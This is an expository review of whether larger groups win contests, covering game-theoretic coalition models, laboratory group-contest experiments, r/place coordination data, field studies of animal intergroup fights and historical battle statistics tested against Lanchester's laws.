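So far one member's effort has been a perfect substitute for another's. Cheikbossian and Fayat (2018), in *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts*, let members' efforts reinforce each other, as they do in a street demonstration, where a hundred thousand people for an hour count for more than a thousand people for a hundred hours. In their model the larger group's odds are

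$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \left(\frac{N_1}{N_2}\right)^{s}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - \frac{1+\mu}{b}$$

Here $\mu$ is 0 for a shared prize and 1 for a divided one. The number $\rho$ is 1 when efforts simply add up, and falls towards 0 as members depend more on one another. Setting $\rho$ to 1 gives Esteban and Ray's odds for both kinds of prize, and so reproduces every winning chance in the table above.

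The worst case for the larger group is a divided prize and a constant cost of effort. The group of 200 then wins 33% of the time when $\rho$ is 1, half the time when $\rho$ is 1/2, and 80% of the time when $\rho$ is 1/4. At 80%, a size advantage of two to one gives odds of four to one, so size does have increasing returns here. But much of this result is built into the formula for group effort. When $\rho$ is 1/2, the same total effort counts for twice as much if it comes from 200 people as from 100. Cheikbossian and Fayat show how much of this bonus a large group needs to overcome free riding (at a constant cost and with a divided prize, $\rho$ must be below 1/2), but not how often real groups have it.

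Depending on nearly every member can also hurt a large group. For example, a few employees who ignore security rules can let a hacker into a whole company. Peña and colleagues call this the "shirker's dilemma", in which a group succeeds only if no more than a fixed number of its members shirk. They model a population in which whichever behaviour benefits individuals more spreads. When cooperating requires a small enough sacrifice, cooperation by most members can last, and the share who cooperate in that state rises towards 100% as groups get larger.

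That state is also more fragile in large groups. Suppose a group can tolerate one shirker and the burden of cooperating is a fifth of the benefit. In groups of ten, cooperation recovers from a setback as long as fewer than about 27% of the population shirk. In groups of 100, it collapses once more than about 2.6% do. This fits Harrison's observation that armies tend to hold or break all at once.

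### Who joins whom

Unlike the members of these groups, a coalition's members can choose their side, and a divided prize gives them a reason to keep the coalition small. The political scientist William Riker argued in the 1960s that when one side's gain is the other's loss and everyone is well informed, people form a *minimum winning coalition*, one just large enough to win. Any further member would take a share of the prize without being needed.

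Suppose that nine equally strong actors compete for a prize of 100, which the winners divide equally. If the larger side always wins, a coalition of five is best for its members, who get 20 each. If luck matters, members can gain by adding an ally to improve their odds. Under the ratio formula with a decisiveness of 2, five allies against four win 61% of the time and expect 12.2 each, while six against three win 80% of the time and expect 13.3. Adding an eighth or ninth member would reduce the others' expected shares. If every winner could enjoy the whole prize, the members would welcome all nine actors.

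Sociologists worked out the same problem for groups of three actors, called *triads*. If the actors have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, any two can beat the third. Even the two weakest have a combined strength of 7 against 5.

Theodore Caplow assumed in 1956 that each member of a triad wants to control as many of the others as possible. An actor controls any weaker ally in its coalition and anyone the coalition defeats. Suppose the three actors are called Five, Four and Three after their strengths. Four gains nothing by joining Five, because it is already stronger than Three and would be controlled by Five. If Four joins Three instead, it controls both of the others. Three benefits from an alliance with either. Caplow therefore predicted that the weakest actor would be in the winning pair, but not which partner it would have.

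William Gamson's 1961 theory predicts a single pair. It assumes that allies expect to divide the prize in proportion to the strength they bring, so each actor prefers the weakest partner with whom it can still win. With a prize of 100, Three gets 43 in an alliance with Four and 37.5 with Five. Four gets 57 with Three and 44 with Five. Three and Four therefore choose each other. Five, who would also have liked Three as a partner, gets nothing, because its greater strength means it would expect a larger share than either of the others would.

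Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, restated both theories mathematically and asked how bargaining would proceed under Caplow's rules. An alliance of the two strongest actors breaks up, because the middle actor would rather join the weakest. If each pair is equally likely to form first, the two weaker actors therefore end up together two thirds of the time. In laboratory games that Vinacke and Arkoff ran with strengths of 2, 3 and 4, the two weaker players allied in 59 of 90 games.

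### What happens after victory

Caplow's and Gamson's models end once a coalition has won. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked in 2008 what the winners would do next. In their model, a stronger coalition always beats a weaker one and removes its members from power for good. The survivors can then form new coalitions against each other, and promises about the future are not binding. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) summarises this model and then changes it.

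Suppose that Three and Four remove Five. Four is stronger than Three, so it then removes Three too. Three can foresee this, so it refuses to join Four. Three and Four each refuse to join Five for the same reason. Every possible alliance has a weaker partner who would be the next victim, so no alliance forms and all three survive. They don't have to trust one another to stay at peace, because each needs the third actor as protection from the second.

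The same reasoning shows that a coalition strong enough to remove a dominant actor can fail to form if one member could dominate the others after the victory. If a fourth actor with a strength of 10 is added, Three, Four and Five can remove it with their combined strength of 12, and each can join safely because the trio will be stable afterwards. In Polborn and Polborn's example, four actors have strengths of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker ones could beat the strongest by 21 to 20, but the actor with 11 would then be stronger than the other two combined and would remove them. Those two therefore refuse to join, and the strongest actor stays.

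Polborn and Polborn kept this structure but made the outcome of a fight uncertain, with the ratio formula giving the stronger side's probability of winning. Until a fight begins, each actor receives a share of the benefits of power equal to its share of total strength. An actor joins an attack if its chance of being the last survivor is greater than its share in peace.

Luck makes some alliances attractive even when the allies know they will fight each other later. If three actors are equally strong and the decisiveness is 2, two of them beat the third 80% of the time, and each then has an even chance against its former ally. Each ally therefore has a 40% chance of taking everything, compared with a 33% share in peace, so both join.

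For Three, Four and Five, a decisiveness of 2 gives these expected shares:

| | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Three and Four attack Five | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| Three and Five attack Four | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| Four and Five attack Three | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Four would most like to attack Five with Three's help, but Three does slightly better in peace and refuses. Four and Five both gain by attacking Three, so they form the alliance that Gamson's theory ruled out. Their victim is the weakest actor, whom Caplow expected to be on the winning side.

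At a decisiveness of 4, no pair would agree to attack, because the weaker partner would be too likely to lose the second fight. But Four can attack Five on its own, and Three must then decide whether to help. Three has a 15% chance of surviving to the end if it stays out, because it will probably have to face Five afterwards, and a 19% chance if it helps Four. It would have preferred peace, which would have given it 25%, but Four's attack has ruled that out, so it joins. Four then has a 60% chance of taking everything.

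Polborn and Polborn find few peaceful trios at any level of decisiveness. No trio is strictly stable when decisiveness is 1 or less, and hardly any is when it is above about 20. Between those values, peace usually requires three clearly different strengths, with the two weaker actors together only just stronger than the strongest. This makes Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's stable trio look like a special case that depends on the stronger side always winning.

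Polborn and Polborn use the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924 as one illustration of their model. Stalin allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Kamenev and Zinoviev, and finally turned on those three. The model fits this sequence of alliances, though it assumes that all the actors foresee such betrayals and know one another's strength. It also leaves out some reasons for peace, such as dislike of risk, which may lead an actor to prefer a certain 45% of the spoils to a 60% chance of all of them. And it holds each actor's strength constant between fights, whereas a real victor may gain resources or lose soldiers.

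### Holding a large coalition together

The kind of prize affects how much allies free ride during a contest and whether they turn on each other after winning. In these models of power, allies compete for a fixed amount of influence, so removing one raises the shares of those who remain. Allies who fight for something they can all enjoy in full, such as safety from an invader, gain nothing by expelling a member. They also suffer less from free riding, since extra members don't reduce anyone's gain.

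If the prize has to be divided, the weaker members need assurance that the stronger ones won't turn on them. A promise alone is worthless in the models, because a member that becomes strong enough to break it will. One solution, which Polborn and Polborn credit to an extension of the 2008 model, is for an actor to destroy some of its own power. If Four reduced its strength to 3, it could still defeat Five with Three's help, by 6 to 5. The two allies would then be equally strong, so Three would have much less to fear, and each could expect half of the power instead of a quarter or a third.

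The destruction caused by fighting can deter two actors from attacking each other even if neither has promised not to. Polborn and Polborn give an example with strengths of 10, 40 and 50 and a decisiveness of 2.2, in which all three actors stay at peace. They then assume that fighting destroys part of the prize, and destroys most when the sides are evenly matched. This gives the two strong actors good reason not to fight each other, but it makes the weak one less safe. The strongest can attack it without destroying much of the prize, and the middle actor stays out because it no longer expects to be attacked next. Measures that make allies trust one another can thus help them gang up on somebody else.

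A coalition whose members trust one another may still suffer from shirking. In a deal between two people, either can respond to cheating by refusing to continue. A large group can't do this as easily, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains. Members who gain enough from the common effort to keep it going alone would lose that benefit if they stopped contributing to punish the rest. They need a punishment or reward that affects only the shirkers, such as a smaller share of the prize.

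Nitzan and Ueda, in *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, study groups that decide in advance how to divide the money they win. A group can divide it equally, according to effort, or by a mix of the two. Paying by effort makes members work harder, but if the whole prize is divided this way, members may compete with each other so hard that they all end up worse off. Each group therefore chooses the mix that is best for its members, which may not be the one that gives it the best chance of winning. Even so, Nitzan and Ueda find that Olson's paradox disappears unless the prize is entirely private. The groups most likely to win also divide the prize more evenly, because they have less need to motivate their members.

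This solution requires a group to know how much each member did, which is harder for an alliance of states or a movement of thousands than for a small team. Punishing shirkers also takes effort, so members may leave it to others. Peña and colleagues suggest that punishment may work only while the number of members who refuse to help punish stays below some limit. If so, punishment is itself a shirker's dilemma and becomes more fragile as the group grows.

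## Experiments with groups of people

Experimenters can check whether people shirk as much as these models predict. In the usual design, students sit at computers and receive some money at the start of each round. Each student may keep it or spend any part of it on tickets for their group, and money spent on tickets is not refunded. The computer then draws one ticket at random, and the group that bought it wins the prize. A group with 30 tickets against 10 therefore has a 75% chance of winning, as in Tullock's formula with a decisiveness of 1.

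Suppose a ticket costs 1 and every member of the winning group receives 100. When each group holds 25 tickets, one more would raise a group's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That is worth 1 to each member, the price of the ticket. As in Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's model, people who care only about their own money should therefore stop buying once their group has 25 tickets, whether it has one member or four. In a group of four, one member might buy all 25 and the other three none.

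### Unequal groups in the laboratory

*Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) found that individuals spent more than theory predicts and that groups spent much more than individuals. *Rent seeking in groups* (Ahn, Isaac and Salmon, 2011) also found heavy overspending in contests between individuals, between groups, and between an individual and a group. According to *Behavior in Group Contests*, a survey of the field by Sheremeta (2015), when two groups of four competed in these experiments, spending reached up to five times the predicted level and few members left the spending to others. When one person faced a group of four, the group spent more and the lone player was unlikely to win.

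Kugler and colleagues (2010) set groups of three against groups of five. The larger group was more likely to win both when the winners split the prize equally and when they divided it according to what each had spent. The theory predicts that the larger group will do better when shares depend on spending, but it predicts the opposite for an equal split. In that case, members of the smaller group should spend 7.8 each and members of the larger group 2.8, so the three would spend 23 in total against 14 and win 63% of the time.

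Rapoport and Bornstein had used the same group sizes in 1989, but each person could contribute only everything or nothing. Members of the larger group contributed less, as Olson expected, but their group still won more often. Levine and Palfrey found the same pattern in voting experiments. Sheremeta reports that larger groups were more likely to win in every experiment on group size up to 2015, including those in which theory predicted an advantage for the smaller group.

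These experiments are good evidence of cause and effect because the experimenter decided how large each side would be. The larger groups were not made up of abler or keener people to begin with, and a weak side could not drop out of the record by giving way before the contest. But Sheremeta's survey, like the tally of animal studies, mostly reports whether the larger side did better, not by how much.

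Why people overspend is still unsettled. Some of the excess probably comes from the pleasure of winning, since people also overspend when they compete alone, by a median of 72% in 30 experiments. The excess is much larger in group contests, so Sheremeta also considers loyalty to one's own group and a general willingness to cooperate. If people buy tickets for reasons like these, the larger group could succeed simply because each additional member brings another allowance and spends some of it, even when the group already has more tickets than the theory predicts.

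People also work harder in contests that involve real effort. In 1993 Erev and colleagues paid people to pick oranges in a grove. Output was 35% higher when a team could earn a bonus by beating another team. It also rose over time in these contests, whereas it tended to fall when there was no contest.

Free riding doesn't disappear, though. March and Sahm (2023) ran an experiment on organisations with several divisions, in which the same effort counted both in contests between divisions and in a contest across the whole organisation. Individuals from smaller divisions had the advantage in the wider contest, partly because they had less reason to free ride. Sheremeta also cites work by Kugler and Bornstein in which one person playing the part of a whole group was usually more likely to win than an actual group, which suggests that unified control can help even when resources are equal.

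### Punishing shirkers

Abbink and colleagues also let group members punish one another. Sheremeta puts the resulting spending at up to nine times the predicted level. In the example with a prize of 100 per member, nine times the prediction would be 225 tickets for a group of four. If the other group bought as many, each would have an even chance of winning prizes worth 400 in total, so its members would pay 225 for something worth 200 on average. Punishment stopped members from shirking, but it could raise spending so much that both groups lost money on average.

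A group that punishes shirkers may still gain if its rivals do not punish theirs. Sääksvuori and colleagues found in 2011 that groups with the power to punish outperformed groups without it. Letting members talk to each other has a similar effect, improving cooperation within each group but making the contest more wasteful. Groups in an experiment by Cason and colleagues consistently chose to talk, even though they earned less as a result.

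The shirker's dilemma, in which a few shirkers can ruin a group's effort, resembles laboratory contests in which the smallest contribution by any member determines the group's effort. Members almost never free ride in these contests, and they learn to match one another's spending. But most laboratory groups have only two to six members, so this is weak evidence against the idea that such cooperation becomes fragile in groups of a hundred.

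### Allies who must divide the prize

Two allies face a further difficulty if they must fight each other after winning. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, studied this with two players who pooled their tickets against a third for a prize of 450. Allies who won split the prize equally under one rule, and bought tickets against each other for all of it under the other.

In theory, each ally would spend 112.5 in that second contest for an even chance of winning 450. Beating the lone player is therefore worth only 112.5 to each ally, compared with 225 if they share the prize peacefully. Allies who foresee the second contest should spend less against the lone player, and their predicted total falls from 50 to 18. The lone player should also spend less, 72 instead of 100, but the pair's chance of winning still falls from 33% to 20%.

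A 2010 draft by Ke and colleagues gives detailed results for 240 students in Munich, who played 12 rounds and changed partners and opponents after each. Under peaceful sharing, the pair spent about 148 in the later rounds and the lone player about 137. Each ally spent a little over half as much as the lone player, compared with the quarter predicted by theory. Those averages give the pair a 52% chance of winning, so having twice as many members was just enough to offset each ally having half as much to gain.

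When the allies knew that they would have to fight each other, the pair's spending fell only to about 134, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The draft concluded that the prospect of this fight did not discourage them, but the version published in 2013 concludes that it reduced the effort they could mobilise together. The draft compared only 12 separate sets of six students under each rule, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Even so, its figures suggest that allies hold back much less than the theory implies.

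The two versions also differ on how hard former allies fought each other, though neither found that fighting side by side made them gentler afterwards. In the draft, they fought about as hard as strangers, together spending 76% of the prize in the later rounds, compared with 80% for strangers and a prediction of 50%. In the published version, Ke and colleagues report that former allies fought harder than strangers. This may be partly because only winning pairs reach the second contest, and people who spend heavily are more likely to win the first.

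In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) let students who had won as allies choose between sharing the winnings and fighting over them. The students fought more often when peaceful sharing would have given them unequal amounts, and the prospect of such a fight weakened them against the outside enemy. Non-binding promises not to attack each other did not help them settle peacefully. This fits the models in which allies can't rely on promises, though the students lost only money when a partner turned on them.

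### Who starts the fight

In all these experiments, the players could not avoid the contest. Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023), in *Do groups fight more?*, let each side choose between competing for a prize and taking a fixed payment, and a coin toss settled any disagreement. The payment was slightly more than a player could expect to gain from the contest, so someone who cared only about money should always have chosen it. When a side was a pair, its members shared the cost and the prize equally, which ruled out free riding, and the rules gave a pair no greater strength than a single player.

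Pairs still chose to fight more often than single players, especially when the partners had chosen to stay together and when they faced a single opponent. Players in these unequal contests also had a biased view of how strong each side was. Being on the larger side can therefore make people more willing to fight even when it gives them no advantage. In a record of real conflicts, this would add fights that the larger side started without having an advantage, and so make size look less useful than it is.

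Players can also create a larger side. In *Alliance Formation in a Side-Taking Experiment*, two players at a time from a group of eight disputed a prize, which the rules awarded to whoever had more supporters. Each player ranked their loyalties to all the others and automatically supported the disputant they ranked higher. Alliances formed quickly and without prompting. Because the larger side won by rule, the experiment shows how people build majorities but can't show how much a majority helps a side win.

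Few of these designs let a victory strengthen the winner. Players usually begin every round with the same allowance and the same number of partners, whoever won the last one. In an exception by Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024), players cooperated to produce benefits, then divided them according to political power, which they won in a contest. When holding power gave a player an advantage in the next contest, cooperation rapidly broke down. This is some evidence that people behave differently when an advantage carries over. However, a laboratory session lasts only an hour or two. The Munich students earned 14 euros on average in about an hour, and nobody could conquer a rival, kill its members or spend years learning from a defeat.

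### A million people and one canvas

Much larger groups competed on r/place, a shared digital canvas that the discussion site Reddit opened to its users in 2017, 2022 and 2023. After colouring one pixel, a user had to wait five minutes to colour another. Anyone could paint over anyone else's work, and fewer than 7% of the pixels placed survived to the end. Users therefore formed coalitions to draw and defend flags, emblems and other pictures. In 2017 about 1.2 million accounts made 16.6 million changes to a canvas of a million pixels.

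In *How Millions Coordinate at Scale*, Wu and Silva (2024) analysed the records of all three events. They measured effort lost to poor coordination by counting moves that repainted a pixel in the colour it already had. Larger coalitions wasted a greater share of their moves in every event, but the difference shrank from 2017 to 2023. Communities had begun to use image overlays, chat channels and automated scripts, which probably helped, though Wu and Silva can't separate the effect of these tools from other changes.

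The typical member of a small coalition, with up to 100 participants, also placed more pixels than the typical member of one with over 1,000. This difference may reflect how Wu and Silva defined membership rather than free riding. They counted anyone who placed a single pixel that matched the final picture, so the members counted for a large flag will include many passers-by who never meant to do more.

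Wu and Silva reconstructed coalitions from the 2017 records so that they could follow those that failed as well as those that survived. They grouped neighbouring pixels of similar colour, then merged groups that the same sets of people tended to work on. They compared coalition sizes after 24, 48 and 72 hours and found that the share of active users in large coalitions grew each time. They plot this growth as curves but do not state its size.

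Wu and Silva suggest that larger coalitions may have been better at defending their pictures. They do not claim more than that because nobody assigned people to coalitions at random, and the same shift would appear if users preferred to join pictures that were already doing well or if neighbouring groups merged.

Their attempt to predict which coalitions would succeed also gives little support to a strong effect of size. They trained a computer model on each coalition's number of participants, picture area, starting time and range of colours. If early size had been decisive, the model should have done well from the start, but for the first 48 hours it did barely better than chance. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the successes without raising false alarms, it scored 0.09 for that period and 0.67 afterwards. Part of the improvement may be because successes were more common later,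 at 38% of cases compared with 13%.

A community's size was a poor guide even to how much work it would do on a picture. Large gaming forums placed fewer pixels than much smaller communities that people had created just for the event, or that represented a country or region. One community created for the event, which set out to turn a corner of the canvas blue, did a lot of work early on but later lost much of its territory. A first attempt at the *Mona Lisa* also failed, but a later group finished it.

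## Field studies of animal groups

Neighbouring groups of wild animals with much the same teeth and claws meet repeatedly for years, and the losers can lose land or their lives, which no laboratory session allows. Morris-Drake, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) report in *Variation between species, populations, groups and individuals in the fitness consequences* that fights between groups caused 17% of adult deaths in one well-studied chimpanzee population and 10% in banded mongooses, which are small African carnivores. But animal groups don't negotiate treaties, pay for help or invent weapons, so their contests can't show how these change the advantage of having more members.

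Gareta García and colleagues found an advantage for larger groups in 25 of 33 studies (76%): 16 of the 20 on contests over territory (80%) and nine of the 13 on contests over food (69%). Size may matter more in contests over territory because losing land harms every member for a long time, which gives them all a reason to fight, while losing a fruit tree deprives some of them of a meal. But there are so few studies that the gap would nearly close if one more of the 13 food studies had found an advantage. These percentages are of studies rather than fights, and a study of few encounters may miss a real advantage.

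### Vervet monkeys and the cost of assembling

Gareta García and colleagues examined 71 encounters between groups of about 20 to 50 vervet monkeys in South Africa to find out why smaller groups of vervets had won more often in one of the studies. They sorted each group's spread into four bands, from under 20 metres to over 100. Being one band more spread out than the rival lowered the logarithm of a group's odds of winning by 0.52 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.94). Such a group would win about 37% of encounters that would otherwise be even (95% interval 28% to 47%).

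Larger groups were more spread out, which could explain why they lost. But 34 of the 71 encounters were between the same two groups, the smallest and the largest. The analysis also did not include the groups' sizes, so it can't separate the effect of spread from the effects of free riding or any other weakness of large groups.

Gareta García and colleagues then built a model in which the size of food patches determines how far a group spreads out. If a fruit tree feeds ten monkeys, a group of ten can feed together, but a larger group needs a second tree, and then a third. When a rival group appears, the monkeys in distant trees have further to travel and must leave their food. The group's total coordination cost therefore rises in steps, by 5 units around each multiple of ten members in their example. The prize is food worth 1 unit to each monkey, up to a total of 10, and all members share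 it equally whether or not they fought.

Each monkey's chance of joining the fight is proportional to its share of the food minus its share of the cost. If the monkeys are as willing as the model allows, the number who turn up from a group of $n$ is

$$S = \min(n, 10) - c(n)$$

where $c(n)$ is the total coordination cost. A group of five sends nearly everyone and a group of eight sends about seven. A group of 15 sends only five, however, and a group of 20 sends two or three. At about 25 members the cost cancels the whole gain, and nobody fights.

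Sharing the food weakens large groups only in combination with the coordination cost. Without that cost, every group of ten or more would send ten fighters, because each monkey's smaller share exactly offsets the larger number of monkeys. Esteban and Ray's model gives the same tie for a divided prize when doubling a member's effort doubles the cost of one more unit of effort.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. With these numbers, a group of 51 would never fight, but the real group of that size took part in 55 of the 71 encounters. Vervets also have a strict rank order that decides who eats first, whereas in the model they share food equally. If high-ranking monkeys can keep most of the food, they have good reason to fight however large the group is. The model is better evidence that small groups can have an advantage than that vervets lose for this reason.

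### Counting the fighters

In some species, the total number of members is the wrong measure of a group's size. Green, Thompson and Cant (2022), in *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success*, used 19 years of records on banded mongooses in Uganda. They had full details of both sides for 90 fights, and tested whether the number of adults, the number of males, or the members' weights and ages best predicted the winner. The best predictors were how many more males a group had than its rival, which had the strongest effect, and how much older its oldest male was. Females often start these conflicts but rarely take part in the physical fighting, so a group can be large without having many fighters.

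The advantage of having an old male does not seem to come from strength, since only 13 of 66 oldest males were also the heaviest in their group. Green and colleagues suggest experience instead, because older males had been in more fights. That evidence is indirect, since almost anything that accumulates over a mongoose's life will increase with age. The advantage also declines when the male is very old. Among groups whose oldest male was older than their rival's, that male averaged 8.3 years old in groups that won and 10.0 in groups that lost. Males over 11 seemed to put their group at a disadvantage.

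According to Gareta García and colleagues, the outcome of a contest between groups of black-and-white colobus monkeys depends on the body size of the dominant male, and additional males may weaken a group if they put mating before fighting.

### Home ground

Location can matter more than numbers. *The role of the residence-effect on the outcome of intergroup encounters* (Koch, Signer and colleagues, 2016) reports a two-year study of eight neighbouring groups of Verreaux's sifakas, a lemur of Madagascar. One animal in each group wore a GPS collar that recorded its position every 15 minutes. An encounter began when two groups came within 42 metres of each other, and the winner was the group that stayed in the area afterwards.

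In Koch and colleagues' study, 624 of 759 encounters between groups had a winner, and relative group size made no detectable difference to which group won. They estimate that a lead of three members would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 53%, with an uncertainty range of about 46% to 60%. Three is a big lead in groups of only three to eight members, so the study comes close to ruling out a strong effect of size. How much of the encounter area each group had used intensively in the previous month did predict the winner. One group reliably beat the other in only two of 13 pairs.

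Koch and colleagues suggest that free riding explains this result. Dominant sifakas get more of the food, so the others have less reason to fight, except perhaps on ground they all depend on. The result can't be explained by members being spread out, because sifakas move together and every member was present at the encounters the researchers watched.

The GPS method records encounters in which one side walked away, which a count of fights would miss. But it may exaggerate the effect of location, because a group would often be the one to stay in the places it uses most even without a contest.

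### Numbers and the decision to fight

Animals often assess numbers before they approach a rival. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* (Macchinizzi, Felisatti and Rugani, 2025) describes a 1994 experiment in which McComb and colleagues played lionesses recordings of unfamiliar lions roaring. The lionesses were less likely to approach when they heard three intruders than one, and their response depended strongly on the ratio of defenders to intruders. Researchers have found similar behaviour in spotted hyenas, chimpanzees, howler monkeys and free-ranging dogs.

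These experiments are good evidence that numbers affect the decision to fight, because the researcher chooses how many intruders the animals hear, but they can't show which side would have won. They also suggest why records of animal fights are a biased sample, since groups that can tell they are outnumbered often stay away. Small differences in group size are harder to detect. Mosquitofish choosing a shoal to join can tell four fish from eight but not four from six.

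Wilson, Britton and Franks (2002), in *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle*, compared chimpanzees' responses to such recordings with a model based on Lanchester's square law. The model predicted the chimpanzees' willingness to enter a contest. It also implied that when both sides have several members, these chimpanzees should fight only if they outnumber their rivals by at least 1.5 to one.

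If fights between chimpanzees followed the square law, a clear margin would be worth waiting for. If nine chimpanzees fought six equally good ones to the death, each of the nine would have about a 25% chance of dying. If seven fought six, the risk for each of the seven would be about 49%. But chimpanzees could wait for a clear margin even if their fights did not follow the law.

### Lanchester's laws in animal fights

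Lanchester was describing guns, and there are good reasons to expect numbers to count for less among animals that bite and grapple. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, point out that a gun does not stop bullets, whereas an animal that is good at injuring others is usually good at protecting itself too. Individual ability therefore helps twice. The size of an animal's own group can also add to its losses, because fighters who must touch their enemies meet more of them when both sides are large. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons write a group's strength as

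$$N^{u}q^{v}$$

where $N$ is the number of fighters and $q$ is the ability of each. The square law has $u = 2$ and $v = 1$, and the linear law has both equal to 1. For animals, they expect $u$ to be below 2 and $v$ above 1. If $u$ is 1 and $v$ is 2, a group that is outnumbered two to one needs fighters only 1.4 times as good to draw, compared with four times under the square law and twice under the linear law. There may also be diminishing returns to ganging up: a second attacker can help a lot against a single enemy, but a tenth may add very little.

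Biologists had already used the square law to explain why army ants rely on large numbers of small workers and why invasive ants tend to be smaller than their relatives, but Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons knew of no study that had checked whether the law predicted deaths in animal fights.

Adams later helped run such a test with termites from Costa Rica. In *An Experimental Test of Lanchester’s Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022) staged 27 battles in small dishes, each with 50 workers split either 25 against 25 or 40 against 10. If all workers fought equally well, the side with 40 would lose about one worker under the square law and ten under the linear law. The larger side had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts.

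Video recordings showed that each termite became more deadly when it had nestmates nearby. This gave the larger group a more than proportional advantage, though not in the way Lanchester described. The result is fairly direct evidence of increasing returns to scale, although the termites had little room to retreat in a dish six centimetres wide. *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* describes an experiment in which *Formica xerophila* ants were more aggressive towards competitors when they perceived themselves as part of the larger group.

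Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, set a fixed number of Australian meat ants, which are strong fighters, against increasing numbers of weaker Argentine ants. Fewer meat ants died in arenas with complex terrain than in simple, open ones. Lymbery explains in CSIRO's *Ant wars* that a large army finds it harder to surround a small one in tunnels or on difficult ground. The team found the same pattern in battles simulated with a computer game. The result supports Lanchester's idea that numbers count for more in the open, but it doesn't show that a group's strength there grows with the square of its numbers.

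Other tests provide weaker evidence than they appear to. Černý, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Applying Linchester’s laws to the interspecific competition of coral reef fish*, point out that some earlier studies looked only at one-on-one fights, for which the two laws make identical predictions because the square of one is one. Their own study recorded which of two species gave way when they met on a reef in French Polynesia. The linear law fitted better than the square law, but body size alone predicted the winner better than either. At most 96 of the 485 encounters they analysed involved a group, and the heaviest species weighed about 180 times as much as the lightest, so numbers had little chance to affect the outcomes.

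### When victory leads to growth

The births at Ngogo followed a gain in land, and smaller gains are common. Sifakas that lost an encounter used that area less over the next month, and Koch and colleagues cite a similar finding for yellow baboons. Whether such gains produce more offspring seems to depend on the species. Morris-Drake and colleagues report that chimpanzee infants are less likely to survive if neighbouring groups put more pressure on their mothers during pregnancy. In banded mongooses, by contrast, conflict between groups is associated with higher survival before birth.

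The type of food may explain the difference. Chimpanzees depend on ripe fruit, which grows in clumps that one group can keep from another, while mongooses eat insects and other small prey that are widely scattered. If this is right, winning makes a group larger mainly when it can keep others away from what it has won. But Morris-Drake and colleagues stress that explanations like this came after the observations and that few species have been studied closely. Most of the evidence is also correlational, though an experiment with cichlid fish found that prolonged conflict with outsiders reduced breeding.

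Groups in these species also stop growing at a fairly small size. *Human group size puzzle* puts the largest groups during periods of violence at around 20 for hyenas, 200 for chimpanzees and a couple of hundred for baboons, and only some of the members fight. Humans can organise joint action, including war, on a much larger scale.

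## Statistics of battles

Historians have recorded the army sizes, losses and winners of thousands of battles. Analysts have used these records to test whether the larger army wins more often and whether losses follow Lanchester's square law. The larger army could win most battles even if the law were wrong.

### Does the larger army win?

Analysts have disagreed for sixty years about whether the larger force tends to win battles. In 1962 Daniel Willard concluded from a large collection of battles that force ratio did not explain who won. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, concluded much the same about the Italian campaign of the Second World War. Sean Clark found that whether numbers helped depended on the century. Yigit (2000), in *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, and Hickman (2023), in *Butcher's Bills*, found that numbers did help.

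| Study | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Willard | 1,088 battles, 1618–1905 | Force ratio did not explain the outcome |
| Fain | 60 engagements in Italy, 1943–44 | Force ratio was a poor predictor |
| Clark | 618 major battles from all recorded history | Numbers decided most battles only in the twentieth century |
| Yigit | 660 battles, 1600–1982 | Force ratio was a valid estimator of the outcome |
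| Hickman | 945 engagements, 1792–1815 | Larger numbers went with victory |

These samples overlap. Willard's includes 485 battles from the wars that Hickman studied, and Yigit's and Fain's data sets both grew out of work by the same group of historians.

The findings also conflict less than they seem to. Yigit sorted 543 of the battles by the number of attackers for each defender:

| Attackers per defender | Battles | Attacker won |
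|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 106 | 68% |
| 2 to 3 | 101 | 63% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 88 | 61% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 104 | 49% |
| 1 or fewer | 144 | 51% |

Attackers who clearly outnumbered the defenders won more often, but force ratio is a poor predictor of any single battle. Always picking the larger side would have correctly predicted the winner in about 57% of these battles, while always picking the attacker would have done so in 58%.

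The odds of winning also rise less than in proportion to the numerical advantage. Attackers with at least three men to every defender won about two thirds of their battles, whereas Tullock's formula with a decisiveness of 1 predicts at least 75%. The old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers is also a poor guide, since attackers with no numerical advantage won about half their battles and those who met the rule still lost about a third.

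Attackers with at least 1.5 men per defender won 64% of their battles, while other attackers won 50%. If the battles were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap this large in samples of this size. Yigit's statistical tests add little to this comparison, because their p-values seem to measure how well a fitted curve matches the data as a whole, rather than whether force ratio matters.

The records are rough. Yigit's summary credits attackers in the Thirty Years' War with 12 wins from 13 battles in which they had no lead in numbers, but the accompanying list of battles shows only eight wins. Correcting this would lower the last figure in the table from 51% to 49%. Hickman reports that 52,000 French soldiers faced 34,000 Prussians at Valmy in 1792, but Yigit's data set lists only 36,000 French, which turns a large lead into a negligible one. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester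 Equations*, the US government introduced errors when it entered the data that Yigit later used. The institute's staff know the data well because they maintain a corrected version, but that version competes with the one they criticize.

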